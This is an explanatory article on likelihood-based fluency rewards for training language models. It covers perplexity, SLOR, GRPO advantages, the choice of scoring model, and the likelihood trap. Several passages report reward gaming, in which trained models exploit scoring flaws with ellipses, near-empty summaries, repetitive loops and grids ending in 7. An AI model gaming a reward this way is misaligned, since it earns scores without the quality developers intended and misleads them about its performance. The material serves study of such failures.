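# Likelihood-based fluency rewards in training language models and their failure modes

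## Background: likelihood, perplexity and training by reward

A fluency reward is a score that rises with the probability a language model gives to a piece of text. Developers use it when they train another language model by reward. That model produces text, a program scores the text, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Scores for correctness, style or content often don't measure fluency, so a model trained on them can drift into repetition or gibberish while its scores keep rising. Developers add a fluency reward to discourage this. The idea goes back at least to 2016, when machine translation researchers rewarded a translation system for sentences to which a separate language model gave high probability.

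### The probability of a text

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks in the model's vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, the program multiplies together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product is the probability of the whole text.

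Suppose a model gives the sentence "The cat slept." these invented probabilities: 0.2 for "The", 0.05 for "cat", 0.1 for "slept" and 0.5 for the full stop. Their product is 0.0005. The product for a long text can be too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. The natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −1.61, −3.00, −2.30 and −0.69. Their sum, −7.60, is the log-likelihood of the sentence. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means the text is more probable.

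Each additional token normally lowers the log-likelihood, so long texts score worse than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect and gives the mean log-likelihood, here −1.90. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, is the exponential of the negated mean log-likelihood, here exp(1.90), or about 6.7. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 6.7 equally probable tokens.

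| Text | Invented token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Mean log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | −7.60 | −1.90 | 6.7 |
| The cat slept on the sofa. | 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | −12.21 | −1.74 | 5.7 |
| Cat the slept. | 0.001, 0.01, 0.002, 0.3 | −18.93 | −4.73 | 114 |

The sentence about the sofa has a lower log-likelihood than "The cat slept." although it is just as natural, and dividing by length reverses their order. The scrambled sentence ranks last on every measure. Language models trained on ordinary text behave similarly. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "There are two midterms" is more probable than "Their are two midterms", which is why such models can help correct grammar. Fluency rewards also rely on models giving well-formed sentences higher probability than malformed ones.

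Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. On the same 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two. Researchers usually compute perplexity to compare models on a fixed text, and the results are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A fluency reward instead uses a fixed model to compare texts.

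Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, whereas perplexity, as used here, describes a single text. If a model can emit only "red", "green" and "blue" and gives each a third, its entropy is 1.10 in natural-log units. If it gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 0.64. A model with entropy near zero produces the same text almost every time.

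### Training by reward

The language model in training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. In one common form of training, a round runs as follows:

1. The policy receives a prompt and samples a group of different texts in response.
2. A reward function gives each text a number.
3. The training program compares each number with the average of the group.
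4. An update to the policy's parameters makes the texts above the average more probable and the texts below it less probable.

The next round starts from the updated policy. No step provides a reference answer to imitate, so training can only reinforce outputs the policy already produces occasionally.

The advantage of a text is how much better it scored than the others in its group, and it sets the size of the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes it by the formula that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives:

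advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four texts with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 thus have advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding ten points to all four rewards would not change these advantages, and a group whose texts all score the same contributes nothing to the update, even if every text in it is wrong. A fluency reward therefore changes the policy through differences in likelihood among the policy's answers to the same prompt, and the absolute level of likelihood has no effect on its own.

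Most recipes add a brake. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) is a charge for moving away from it. For a sampled text the training program subtracts from the reward

β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference model)

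where β is a weight that the developer chooses. If training has made a text ten times as probable as it was at the start, the charge is β times the logarithm of ten, about 2.3β. Some recipes do without the brake: *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) drops it so as not to constrain diversity and to allow more exploration.

The scoring model is the language model whose probabilities the training program uses to compute the fluency reward. It is easy to confuse with the reference model because it is usually frozen too, but the reference model is used to compute the KL penalty. That penalty is zero while the policy is unchanged and positive on average after any change. The fluency reward does not depend on where the policy started. It is higher for likelier text, and in its plain form it keeps rising until the text has a probability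 of one.

### What "good text" can mean

Smith (2017) writes in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* that a good English sentence is grammatical, is meaningful and fits its context. A slightly different division is more practical for text that a model generates on request. Such text is fluent if it is well formed and reads naturally, faithful if its content agrees with the source or the facts, and useful if it does what the reader needed. "The dog is barking" is a fluent but unfaithful translation of the French sentence "Le chat dort" ("The cat is sleeping"), while "Cat the sleeping is" keeps the content but is not fluent. A summary can be fluent and faithful but not useful if it leaves out the one fact the reader asked for.

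Designers intend a fluency reward to measure fluency alone, and improving fluency need not improve a text's other qualities. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) studied models that read a document and write a question about it. They built separate rewards for fluency, for relevance to the document and for whether the document answers the question. People then rated questions on 200 documents. After training on the fluency reward alone, the mean fluency rating rose from 3.98 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the answerability rating fell from 0.67 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both changes were small, but they give no sign that improving fluency made the questions more useful. Across the ratings, Xie and colleagues found only a weak correlation between fluency and answerability.

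Readers' judgments of fluency and relevance overlap. In the same study, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.79, and the relevance reward raised the fluency rating to 4.24, higher than the fluency reward did.

### Broken text that earns a high reward

A task reward is any reward for what the text should achieve, such as a correct answer, a given style or certain content. The reason to add a fluency reward is that broken language can often earn the task reward. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) collected and produced examples of this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. In one example, a dialogue agent that earlier researchers had trained to negotiate successfully ended up producing nonsensical sentences because nothing in its reward concerned the wording.

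Their own experiments used rewards learned from human annotations. In one, a scorer estimated whether each token of a Chinese–English translation was free of error. The annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct, so the scorer rewarded them. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translator started at 23.1 on BLEU, a standard quality measure based on overlap with human translations, and no run of the reward training exceeded 21.0. In another run the favoured token was "conduct", and the system wrote that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". A summarizer rewarded only for faithfulness to its source articles learned to write summaries of one or two tokens, which contain almost nothing that could be false.

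Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns a high reward through a flaw or gap in the scoring, without the quality that the reward is meant to measure. Pang and colleagues prefer the term "reward gaming", since "hacking" can also cover tampering with the reward mechanism. Over-optimization is a related idea and means raising the measured reward past the point where the real quality begins to fall. A reward that is accurate on ordinary text can still fail in this way, because training keeps shifting the policy's output towards text that the reward scores too highly.

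Their clearest demonstration replaces language with Sudoku, where anyone can check whether an answer is valid. The reward came from a classifier that was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but its million training grids included 500 invalid ones that all ended in 7 and were labeled "valid". During training, the reward rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 85% of the policy's grids then ended in 7, and fewer than 15% of its answers were valid at any stage. A model trained to imitate the positive examples, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

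The translation runs used a KL penalty, so the penalty does not reliably prevent this. In a further translation experiment, long outputs grew more repetitive as the reward rose, even with a large penalty weight. This is a reason to add a reward term that scores the language directly. A scoring model trained on ordinary English would probably give "conduct the evidence" a low probability, and the policy would lose reward for writing it. The model is less certain to give low probabilities to ellipses, two-token summaries and loops of repeated phrases. The fluency reward is also a proxy for a quality that people care about, so it is exposed to the same hazard as the task rewards it is supposed to correct.

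### An early case: dual learning for translation

Translation systems traditionally learn from parallel text, sentences paired with their human translations, which is expensive to collect. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, a paper that later work also cites as He et al., looked for a way to learn from monolingual text instead. They trained two translation models together, one from English to French and one from French to English, on a round trip:

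1. The English–French model translates an English sentence into French.
2. A frozen language model for French computes the log-likelihood of the translation. This is the fluency reward, r₁.
3. The French–English model computes the log-probability of the original English sentence given the French one. This is the reconstruction reward, r₂.
4. The total reward is r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂, where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and both translation models receive an update.

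The same game also starts from French sentences. r₁ measures fluency, and the reconstruction reward measures faithfulness to the original meaning. The French language model has no access to the English original, so a natural French sentence with the wrong meaning can score well on r₁. With the reconstruction reward alone, the two translation models could in principle settle on a private code that is not French, as long as the English can be recovered from it.

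Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005 by cross-validation, so a point of fluency reward counted about one two-hundredth as much as a point of reconstruction reward. As further safeguards, they started with two translation models already trained on parallel text. Parallel sentences also made up half of each batch at the start of dual learning, a share that then fell to zero. They generated the intermediate translations by searching for high-probability outputs, because random sampling sometimes produced unreasonable ones.

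With 10% of the 12 million available sentence pairs, dual learning raised the French–English BLEU score from the 22.27 of ordinary training to 27.50, about the same as the 27.49 that ordinary training reached with all the pairs. From English to French, it raised the score from 25.32 to 28.73. These figures measure the effect of the whole procedure, not the language model's separate contribution.

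Two years later, Sestorain, Ciaramita and colleagues (2018) applied the scheme to Spanish and French in *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation*, without any Spanish–French sentence pairs. They started from one multilingual model trained to translate between English and each of the two languages. They called this model the policy and the log-likelihood term the "fluency reward". They subtracted the batch's average reward from each reward, much as GRPO later did within groups, and reused α = 0.005 without tuning it. A simpler type of model reached lower perplexity than their modest language models on the same data, but they considered theirs good enough for a coarse measure of fluency. BLEU rose from 10.02 to 35.54 for Spanish to French and from 6.25 to 38.83 for French to Spanish. Translation to and from English, which the reward training left out, got worse. English to Spanish, for example,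 fell from 49.00 to 37.05.

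## How likelihood becomes a reward: the formulas and the choice of scoring model

The dual-learning systems of 2016 and 2018 used the log-likelihood of a translation as their fluency reward. Later researchers used other formulas to compute rewards from the same token probabilities. These formulas can rank two texts in opposite orders, and they create different incentives for output length.

In an invented example, text A has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 under the scoring model. Text B has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.4 under the same model.

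| Formula | Text A | Text B | Higher reward | Effect of one more token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | −3.91 | −7.33 | A | Lowers the reward |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.02 | 0.00066 | A | Lowers the reward |
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.98 | −0.92 | B | Raises it if the token is more predictable than the text so far |
| Negative perplexity | −2.66 | −2.50 | B | Same as for the mean log-likelihood |
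| Mean token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie | Raises it if the token's probability is above the mean |
| Summed token probability | 1.60 | 3.20 | B | Raises the reward |

### Sums and means

Each additional token normally lowers an answer's summed log-likelihood, so a policy rewarded with this sum does better by stopping sooner. Among equally natural answers, the shortest tends to get the highest reward.

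*Thinking-while-speaking* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the sum to train a speech model that alternates between silent reasoning and spoken fragments, which can sound disjointed when played one after another. The training program joins the fragments into one answer and sums its log-probabilities under a frozen model that is also given the question. An answer receives the reward only if it is correct and scores above its group's average. The paper normalizes the scores before this comparison but gives no formula, so it is unclear whether the incentive to be brief remains. Adding the reward raised the fluency grade, assigned by another language model on a scale from 0 to 2, from 1.74 to 1.83. Rewriting the training data in a more conversational style had already raised the grade by the same amount, from 1.65 to 1.74.

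*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses the average score per token rather than the sum in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. With summed scores, the gap between two responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality.

However, the mean has its own length incentive. Adding a token raises the mean whenever the token's probability exceeds the geometric mean of the probabilities so far, which is 0.38 for text A. A fifth token with a probability of 0.9 would raise text A from −0.98 to −0.80, past text B. Such tokens are common. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, only about 20% of token positions have much influence on how the text continues. At the other positions, the most likely token often has a probability above 0.9. The paper averages over only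 the uncertain 20% because the predictable tokens dilute the signal. In a fluency reward, the same dilution would let a policy offset an awkward word with a few stock phrases.

Short texts also tend to score worse because their tokens have less context to make them predictable. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of several sample continuations. The highest is for a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place, and the paper notes that a surprising word affects perplexity more in a short sentence.

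These incentives arise because the policy controls the length of the text it is scored on. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared sums and means in a setting where the reward is the likelihood of a fixed reference answer after the policy's reasoning. The policy can't shorten that answer, so averaging only changes how much each training question counts. They also tested the probability of the whole answer without a logarithm. On long answers, this probability was too close to zero for the policy to learn from. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.4 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

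### Perplexity

Xie and colleagues rewarded their question generator with negative perplexity:

reward = −exp(−mean log-likelihood)

Negative perplexity ranks texts in the same order as the mean log-likelihood but spaces them differently. Perplexity grows exponentially as the mean falls, so bad texts are far from the rest. The three example sentences about the cat had perplexities of 6.7, 5.7 and 114. If they formed a group in GRPO, the two good sentences would get advantages of 0.70 and 0.72 with negative perplexity, and 0.65 and 0.76 with the mean log-likelihood. A single scrambled sentence nearly erases the difference between the good ones with negative perplexity. This is useful if the aim is only to suppress gibberish, but it leaves little signal for improving text that is already passable.

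Logarithmic spacing also matches human ratings more closely. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, scored 2,955 texts that four automatic systems had shortened, and compared the scores with people's fluency ratings. With the same word-based language model, mean log-likelihood had a Pearson correlation of 0.403 with the ratings, while perplexity had a correlation of 0.325. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Both formulas rank the texts identically, so the difference comes only from the spacing of the scores.

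Older training methods needed a fixed number to separate good rewards from bad ones. Xie and colleagues used −10, so an update reinforced questions with a perplexity below 10 and suppressed the rest. For training on open-ended reasoning, *OPERA* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold is a problem because some prompts are inherently harder, and their answers have higher perplexity whatever the policy does. *OPERA* instead compares the perplexities of several attempts at the same prompt, and GRPO's advantage formula has a similar effect.

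Training on the fluency reward also shortened the questions in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The untrained generator's questions were 1.44 times as long as the human-written ones, and training reduced the ratio to 1.14. Perplexity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the relevance and answerability rewards, which don't use it, reduced the ratio to 1.25 and 1.17.

A recent variant combines perplexity with a measure of repetition. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Less Redundancy*, used GRPO to train a model that looks at street scenes and gives short spoken reminders to blind and low-vision pedestrians. Their fluency reward is

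reward = D / (D + perplexity)

where D is the number of distinct word sequences of a given length divided by the number of all such sequences in the text. D is at most 1 and perplexity at least 1, so the reward lies between 0 and 0.5. Dividing top and bottom by D shows that the reward depends only on the ratio of perplexity to D. Repetition that halves D therefore costs nothing if it also halves the perplexity, and it pays if the perplexity falls further. D also tends to be higher in short texts, which have less room to repeat themselves. Li and colleagues control length with a separate reward that is highest at a chosen number of words.

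### Token probabilities without the logarithm

Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to rewrite sentences in another style, such as turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Their fluency reward at each step is the probability of the chosen token given the tokens before it.

Leaving out the logarithm makes the reward much less sensitive to single improbable tokens. If one of the eight tokens in text B had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.4, the mean token probability would fall only from 0.40 to 0.35, while the perplexity would more than double, from 2.5 to 5.3. This helps sentences that contain an unusual name, but also sentences that contain one glaring mistake. Texts A and B tie in the table on mean token probability, but the uneven text A has a lower mean log-likelihood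 because, with the logarithm, a drop below the average probability lowers the score more than an equal rise above it raises the score.

Probabilities are positive, so their sum grows with every token. A policy rewarded with the sum over a whole text could increase its reward by rambling, even with fairly improbable words. Upadhyay and colleagues avoided this by crediting each token with only its own reward, so adding more tokens later does not increase the reward for the current one.

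*A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2019) had earlier applied a similar reward to editing. One part of the system picks a position in a sentence, and another inserts, replaces or deletes a word there. The fluency reward is the probability of the new word given all the other words in the sentence, computed by averaging the outputs of two models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left.

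The words to the right of a position can change which candidate scores higher. In "The soup was ___ and nobody finished it", a left-to-right model may give "delicious" a higher probability than "bland" because it uses only the words before the blank. The backward model uses the rest of the sentence as context and can give "bland" the higher probability. The formula has no length term because it scores a single word. During training, the system also chose among insertion, replacement and deletion at random, so it could not learn to raise the reward by adding or deleting words.

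### SLOR: subtracting word frequency

All the formulas so far give lower rewards to rare words. Kann and colleagues illustrate the problem with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a language model will most likely give the first a higher probability because France appears more often in its training text. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which they took over from linguistic research on how acceptable sentences sound, corrects for this:

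SLOR = (log-likelihood of the text − sum of the log-frequencies of its tokens) / number of tokens

The frequency of a token is its share of all tokens in a large corpus, regardless of context. Suppose the scoring model gives "France" a probability of 0.02 at the end of the sentence and "Tuvalu" 0.0002, and "France" is also a hundred times as frequent in the corpus. The mean log-likelihoods of the six-word sentences then differ by 0.77, but their SLOR values are the same, because SLOR measures how much more probable the words are in context than their frequencies alone would make them.

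In the comparison with human ratings, SLOR reached a correlation of 0.454, against 0.403 for the mean log-likelihood. The gap narrowed, to 0.437 against 0.413, when Kann and colleagues split words into smaller pieces, as most current language models do. Rare words then consist largely of more common pieces, so the frequency term has less to correct. All these correlations are modest, and they fall further, to between 0.26 and 0.36, when word-based SLOR ranks the outputs of one shortening system at a time. This test is more relevant to a reward, because training compares texts from a single policy.

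The token frequencies in SLOR have to match the language model, because otherwise a difference in SLOR could reflect a mismatch between corpora. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), a study of unusual English constructions, takes them from the corpus and tokenizer used for the model. *Keep Calm and Switch On!* (2019), on replacing words in a text while keeping it fluent, measures length in characters, so the score depends less on how a vocabulary divides words. It also rescales SLOR to between 0 and 1, which would make it easier to combine with other scores.

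These papers use SLOR to evaluate finished text. As a training reward, it would create a new incentive to repeat unusual words, because it scores words highest when they are rare in general but predictable in context, as a rare name is when repeated. If a name makes up one in ten million tokens and its second mention has a probability of 0.5, that mention contributes log(0.5 × 10,000,000), or about 15.4, before the division by length. An ordinary "the" with a probability of 0.5 and a frequency of 5% contributes 2.3. Like the mean log-likelihood, SLOR rises with any additional token that scores above the text's current average.

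### General or domain-specific scoring models

The scoring model gives low probabilities to whatever was rare in its training text, whether or not it is wrong. Developers can use a general-purpose model or tune one on text similar to what the policy should produce. Xie and colleagues tuned a model on the questions in their dataset, and Upadhyay and colleagues tuned one on the reviews and forum posts that their policy had to rewrite. Wu and colleagues trained a separate language model for each target style, using sentences in that style.

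Tuning a scoring model on text from one field raises the likelihood it assigns to that field's vocabulary. A model tuned on medical reports will score "afebrile" as an ordinary word, whereas a general model may score it like a mistake. But tuning also lowers the scores of text from outside the field. *GenAug* (2020), which tunes GPT-2 on two million reviews and uses it to measure fluency, notes that text less likely to occur in such reviews typically has higher perplexity. A fluency reward based on this model would therefore partly reward text for resembling a review.

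A scoring model can still be useful when it was trained on a different genre from the text it scores. Kann and colleagues trained their model on news and applied it to news, letters, journal articles and non-fiction. In every genre except letters, SLOR matched human ratings better than all the measures based on overlap with human-written reference texts. They expected that a model trained on the same genre as the text it scores might do better still.

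Dialect is harder to accommodate than vocabulary. In African American English, "She be working late" is a regular way to say that she habitually works late. A scoring model trained mostly on newspapers will likely give this sentence a low probability, and SLOR offers little help because every word is common and only the combination is rare. Such a reward would push a policy towards the standard form even when the user writes in the dialect.

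Tuning on the target data doesn't solve the problem of rare names either. Xie and colleagues found two generated questions with the same fault, a name repeated after the question mark. "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" received a high reward, while the same question about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi received a low one. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this bias as long as every answer contains the name. But an answer that says "the director" instead avoids the penalty for the rare name and can receive a higher reward for being vaguer.

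### Scoring with or without the prompt

Xie and colleagues' scoring model was given each question without the document it was about. Du and colleagues used a model that was given the user's question before the answer. This context matters most for names and technical terms. For example, one of Du and colleagues' test questions asks about the age of the sister of a boy called Djibo. A model given only the answer would assign the name a low probability, while a model that has already processed the name in the question can assign it a higher one.

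Including the prompt when scoring also makes the fluency reward partly a reward for relevance, because a well-written answer to a different question no longer scores as well as a relevant one. The reward then also favors content to which the scoring model assigns high probability given the prompt. If that content includes a common misconception, the misconception will tend to score higher than the correction, which is one reason to restrict the reward to correct answers, as Du and colleagues do. Copying phrases from the prompt also becomes an easy way to raise the reward, because text that has just occurred is easy to predict.

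### A separate model or a frozen copy of the policy

The scoring model can be a frozen copy of the policy, in which case it is also the reference model for the KL penalty. Du and colleagues appear to have done this, since they call their scorer the reference model and say the reward adds almost no overhead to standard GRPO, which often keeps such a copy in memory anyway. A copy uses the same tokens as the policy and is already adapted to the task's format. But if the policy overused certain phrases before training, the copy will assign them high likelihood and the reward will favor them.

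The fluency reward and the KL penalty behave differently even when both use the reference model. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward amounts to adding β times the text's log-probability under the reference model and subtracting β times its log-probability under the policy. The fluency reward has only the first of these terms, so it doesn't penalize the policy for making any one text very probable. Du and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which would have done so.

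A separate scoring model can correct habits that a copy of the trained model would share, but it requires running another model. *RCSD* (2026) uses one for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them. The small model's reward includes the log-likelihood that the large model assigns to the draft given the prompt. High likelihood is close to the actual goal here, because the large model accepts drafts to which it assigns high probability, whereas in a fluency reward it is only a proxy for fluency.

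Freezing the scoring model matters in either case, because if it changed along with the policy, the policy could raise its reward just by becoming more confident in what it already writes.

### Reward per token and reward per text

A program can give the fluency reward once for a finished text or separately for each token. With a single reward, every token receives the same advantage. If a policy writes "The cats sleeps on the sofa" and the sentence scores below average, the update makes "The", "on" and "sofa" less probable along with "sleeps". Other samples that use those words in good sentences will correct this over time, but learning is slow.

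A summed log-likelihood reward can be split among tokens without changing the average update. Each token's reward is its log-probability, and the program credits each token with its own reward plus those of all later tokens. The updates are less noisy than with a single reward at the end, because a token's credit no longer includes the rewards of earlier tokens.

Upadhyay and colleagues set the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count towards an earlier token, to zero. Each token is therefore credited only with its own reward, even when it makes later tokens less likely. After "She became", for example, a scoring model may give "a" a higher probability than "an". If the next word is "engineer", "a" keeps its high reward and "engineer" gets the low reward for the mismatch. If later rewards also counted towards "a", the policy could learn from them that "an" was the better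 choice.

The short-sighted per-token rewards nevertheless worked better in tests than the roll-out method, which estimates the value of an unfinished sentence by completing it and scoring the result. Per-token rewards produced 22% better style transfer by human evaluation, needed 2.5 times fewer samples and trained seven times faster. The comparison changed the rewards for style and content as well as fluency, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding fluency token by token.

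Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, argue for giving the reward once, when the text is finished. They use a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps. Their policy only chooses how strongly the instructions steer the model at each step. They reason that a score for a half-masked text can at best equal the expected reward of the finished text, and that early states contain too little information to predict that reward well. The argument is weaker for a model that writes from left to right, because its early tokens are final and the scoring model can compute their log-probabilities at once.

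Whether a local reward helps also depends on the decision it guides. Wu and colleagues used their single-word reward to train the part of the system that chooses the new word, but not the part that chooses where to edit. They found the reward too local for choosing where to edit and expected it to make the updates noisier.

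## Whether likely text is fluent text

The argument for a fluency reward has three steps:

1. Among ordinary sentences, people judge the more probable ones more acceptable.
2. The same relation holds for any text the policy might produce.
3. Raising the likelihood of the policy's text therefore makes it more fluent.

Studies of human ratings only moderately support the claim that likelier sentences are more fluent, even among ordinary sentences. The claim does not hold for all text, because the most probable texts tend to be repetitive or empty, so it can be true only over part of the range of likelihood.

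### Ratings of ordinary sentences

Linguists often ask speakers how acceptable a sentence sounds, which is not quite the same as asking whether it is grammatical. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but sounds wrong to most people. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) tested whether language models could predict acceptability ratings. According to Kann and colleagues, Lau, Clark and Lappin created flawed sentences by machine-translating text into another language and back. People's ratings correlated strongly with the sentences' normalized log-probabilities, and neural language models gave the best results.

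In Kann and colleagues' own test on shortened texts, three to five people rated each text's fluency from 1 to 3. Mean log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.403 with these ratings, so it accounted for about 16% of their variation. Disagreement among the raters explains part of the remaining variation. Their agreement was 0.337, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no automatic measure could have come close to a correlation of 1. The best measure that compared outputs with several human-written versions did only slightly better than likelihood, with a correlation of 0.429.

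Most of the texts in this test were poor. Three of the four shortening systems had average ratings between 1.30 and 1.51, near the bottom of the scale, and the fourth had 2.22. The correlation is therefore mainly evidence that likelihood helps separate broken text from passable text. Within a single system's output, where quality varied less, the correlation for mean log-likelihood was between 0.13 and 0.34. A policy that already writes well will produce answers that vary even less in fluency, so likelihood is probably a weaker guide still to which one reads best.

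None of the four systems was trained against the language model that scored its output. A policy with a fluency reward is trained against its scorer, and it can move towards producing texts that no rater in this study saw.

### Text more probable than human writing

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when a program searches for highly probable text. They used several decoding methods to have GPT-2 Large, a language model released that year, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, then computed the perplexity of the results under the same model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search, as used in this study, extends the 16 most probable unfinished texts in parallel. The other methods draw tokens at random, some of them only from the more probable candidates.

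| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, with extra weight on the top ones | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |
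| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A text counts as ending in a loop if its last phrase occurs at least three times in a row. One beam-search continuation of a story about talking unicorns in the Andes kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Such loops have high likelihood because a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs.

A better search doesn't solve the problem, because the model itself gives some bad outputs higher probability than good ones. With 64 or more parallel candidates, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar result for translation, where Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the most probable output was usually an empty string.

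Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people's ratings of text change with its likelihood. They selected 100 continuations with widely varying log-likelihoods under GPT-2, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average quality rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. The continuations were 30 tokens long, so the peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

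When the prompt was a complaint about a company's phone menu, a continuation made of garbled names had a log-likelihood of −229, a reasonable continuation had −86, and one that copied the complaint word for word had −23. At 30 tokens, these are perplexities of about 2,100, 18 and 2.

The exact turning point is uncertain. Each point on the curve averages only five texts, and the raters judged overall quality, not just fluency. Agreement among raters in the same project was also low, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

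Zhang and colleagues trace the poor quality of unrestricted samples to how language models learn. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to a text in its data, so good text usually ends up with a fairly high probability. Training is less effective at stopping the model from giving probability to bad text. A fluency reward depends on likely text being good, which can be false even when good text is likely.

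Ordinary samples can also hide the point at which the relation between likelihood and quality reverses. For one prompt, 99.5% of the samples had log-likelihoods below that point, so a developer who compared likelihood with quality on such samples would see almost nothing of the reversal.

### Why human text is not the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the gap between human text and the most probable text is a property of language, not just a defect of GPT-2. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers in conversation avoid stating the obvious. If every word in a sentence is predictable, the reader learns little from it. If they are right, a larger scoring model will not make the most probable text resemble human writing.

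Information theory offers a related explanation that doesn't depend on speakers' intentions. Meister and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would be surprised. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so random flips almost always give a mixed sequence. The outcomes that are likely when taken together form the typical set, which often excludes the most probable sequence.

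Membership in the typical set depends on information content, the negative logarithm of a probability. The average information content per symbol has to be close to its expected value, which is the entropy. Meister and colleagues propose a stricter condition for language that applies to every word:

| −log p(word given the words before it) − entropy at that position | < ε

Here p is the probability under the language model and ε is a small tolerance. The model in the background section gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" and "blue" 0.1 each, so its entropy is 0.64. The information content of "red" is 0.22, which is 0.42 below the entropy, and that of "green" is 2.30, which is 1.66 above it. "Red" is therefore the more typical choice. When many continuations are plausible, the entropy is higher, and the most probable word can be too predictable to be typical.

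Meister and colleagues tested the idea by computing this difference for every token of human-written text from three text generation tasks. The differences clustered around zero. In earlier work, text from several common generation methods had much lower information content than the models' entropy would predict. The clustering is only a tendency, since human text also contains surprising words. In Holtzman and colleagues' comparison, token probabilities varied much more in human text than in beam-search text.

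A plain fluency reward favors low information content at every position. A reward based on typicality would instead favor information content near its expected value, which depends on the context. Mean log-likelihood also lets predictable passages make up for a grammatical error elsewhere, but human judges do not seem to do this, according to research that Meister and colleagues cite.

### Perplexity as an evaluation measure

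Researchers use perplexity both to evaluate generated text and as a training signal, usually assuming that lower is better. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, list it among the measures that need no reference text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* describes it as the standard fluency check in research on steering, which changes a model's internal activations to influence its output.

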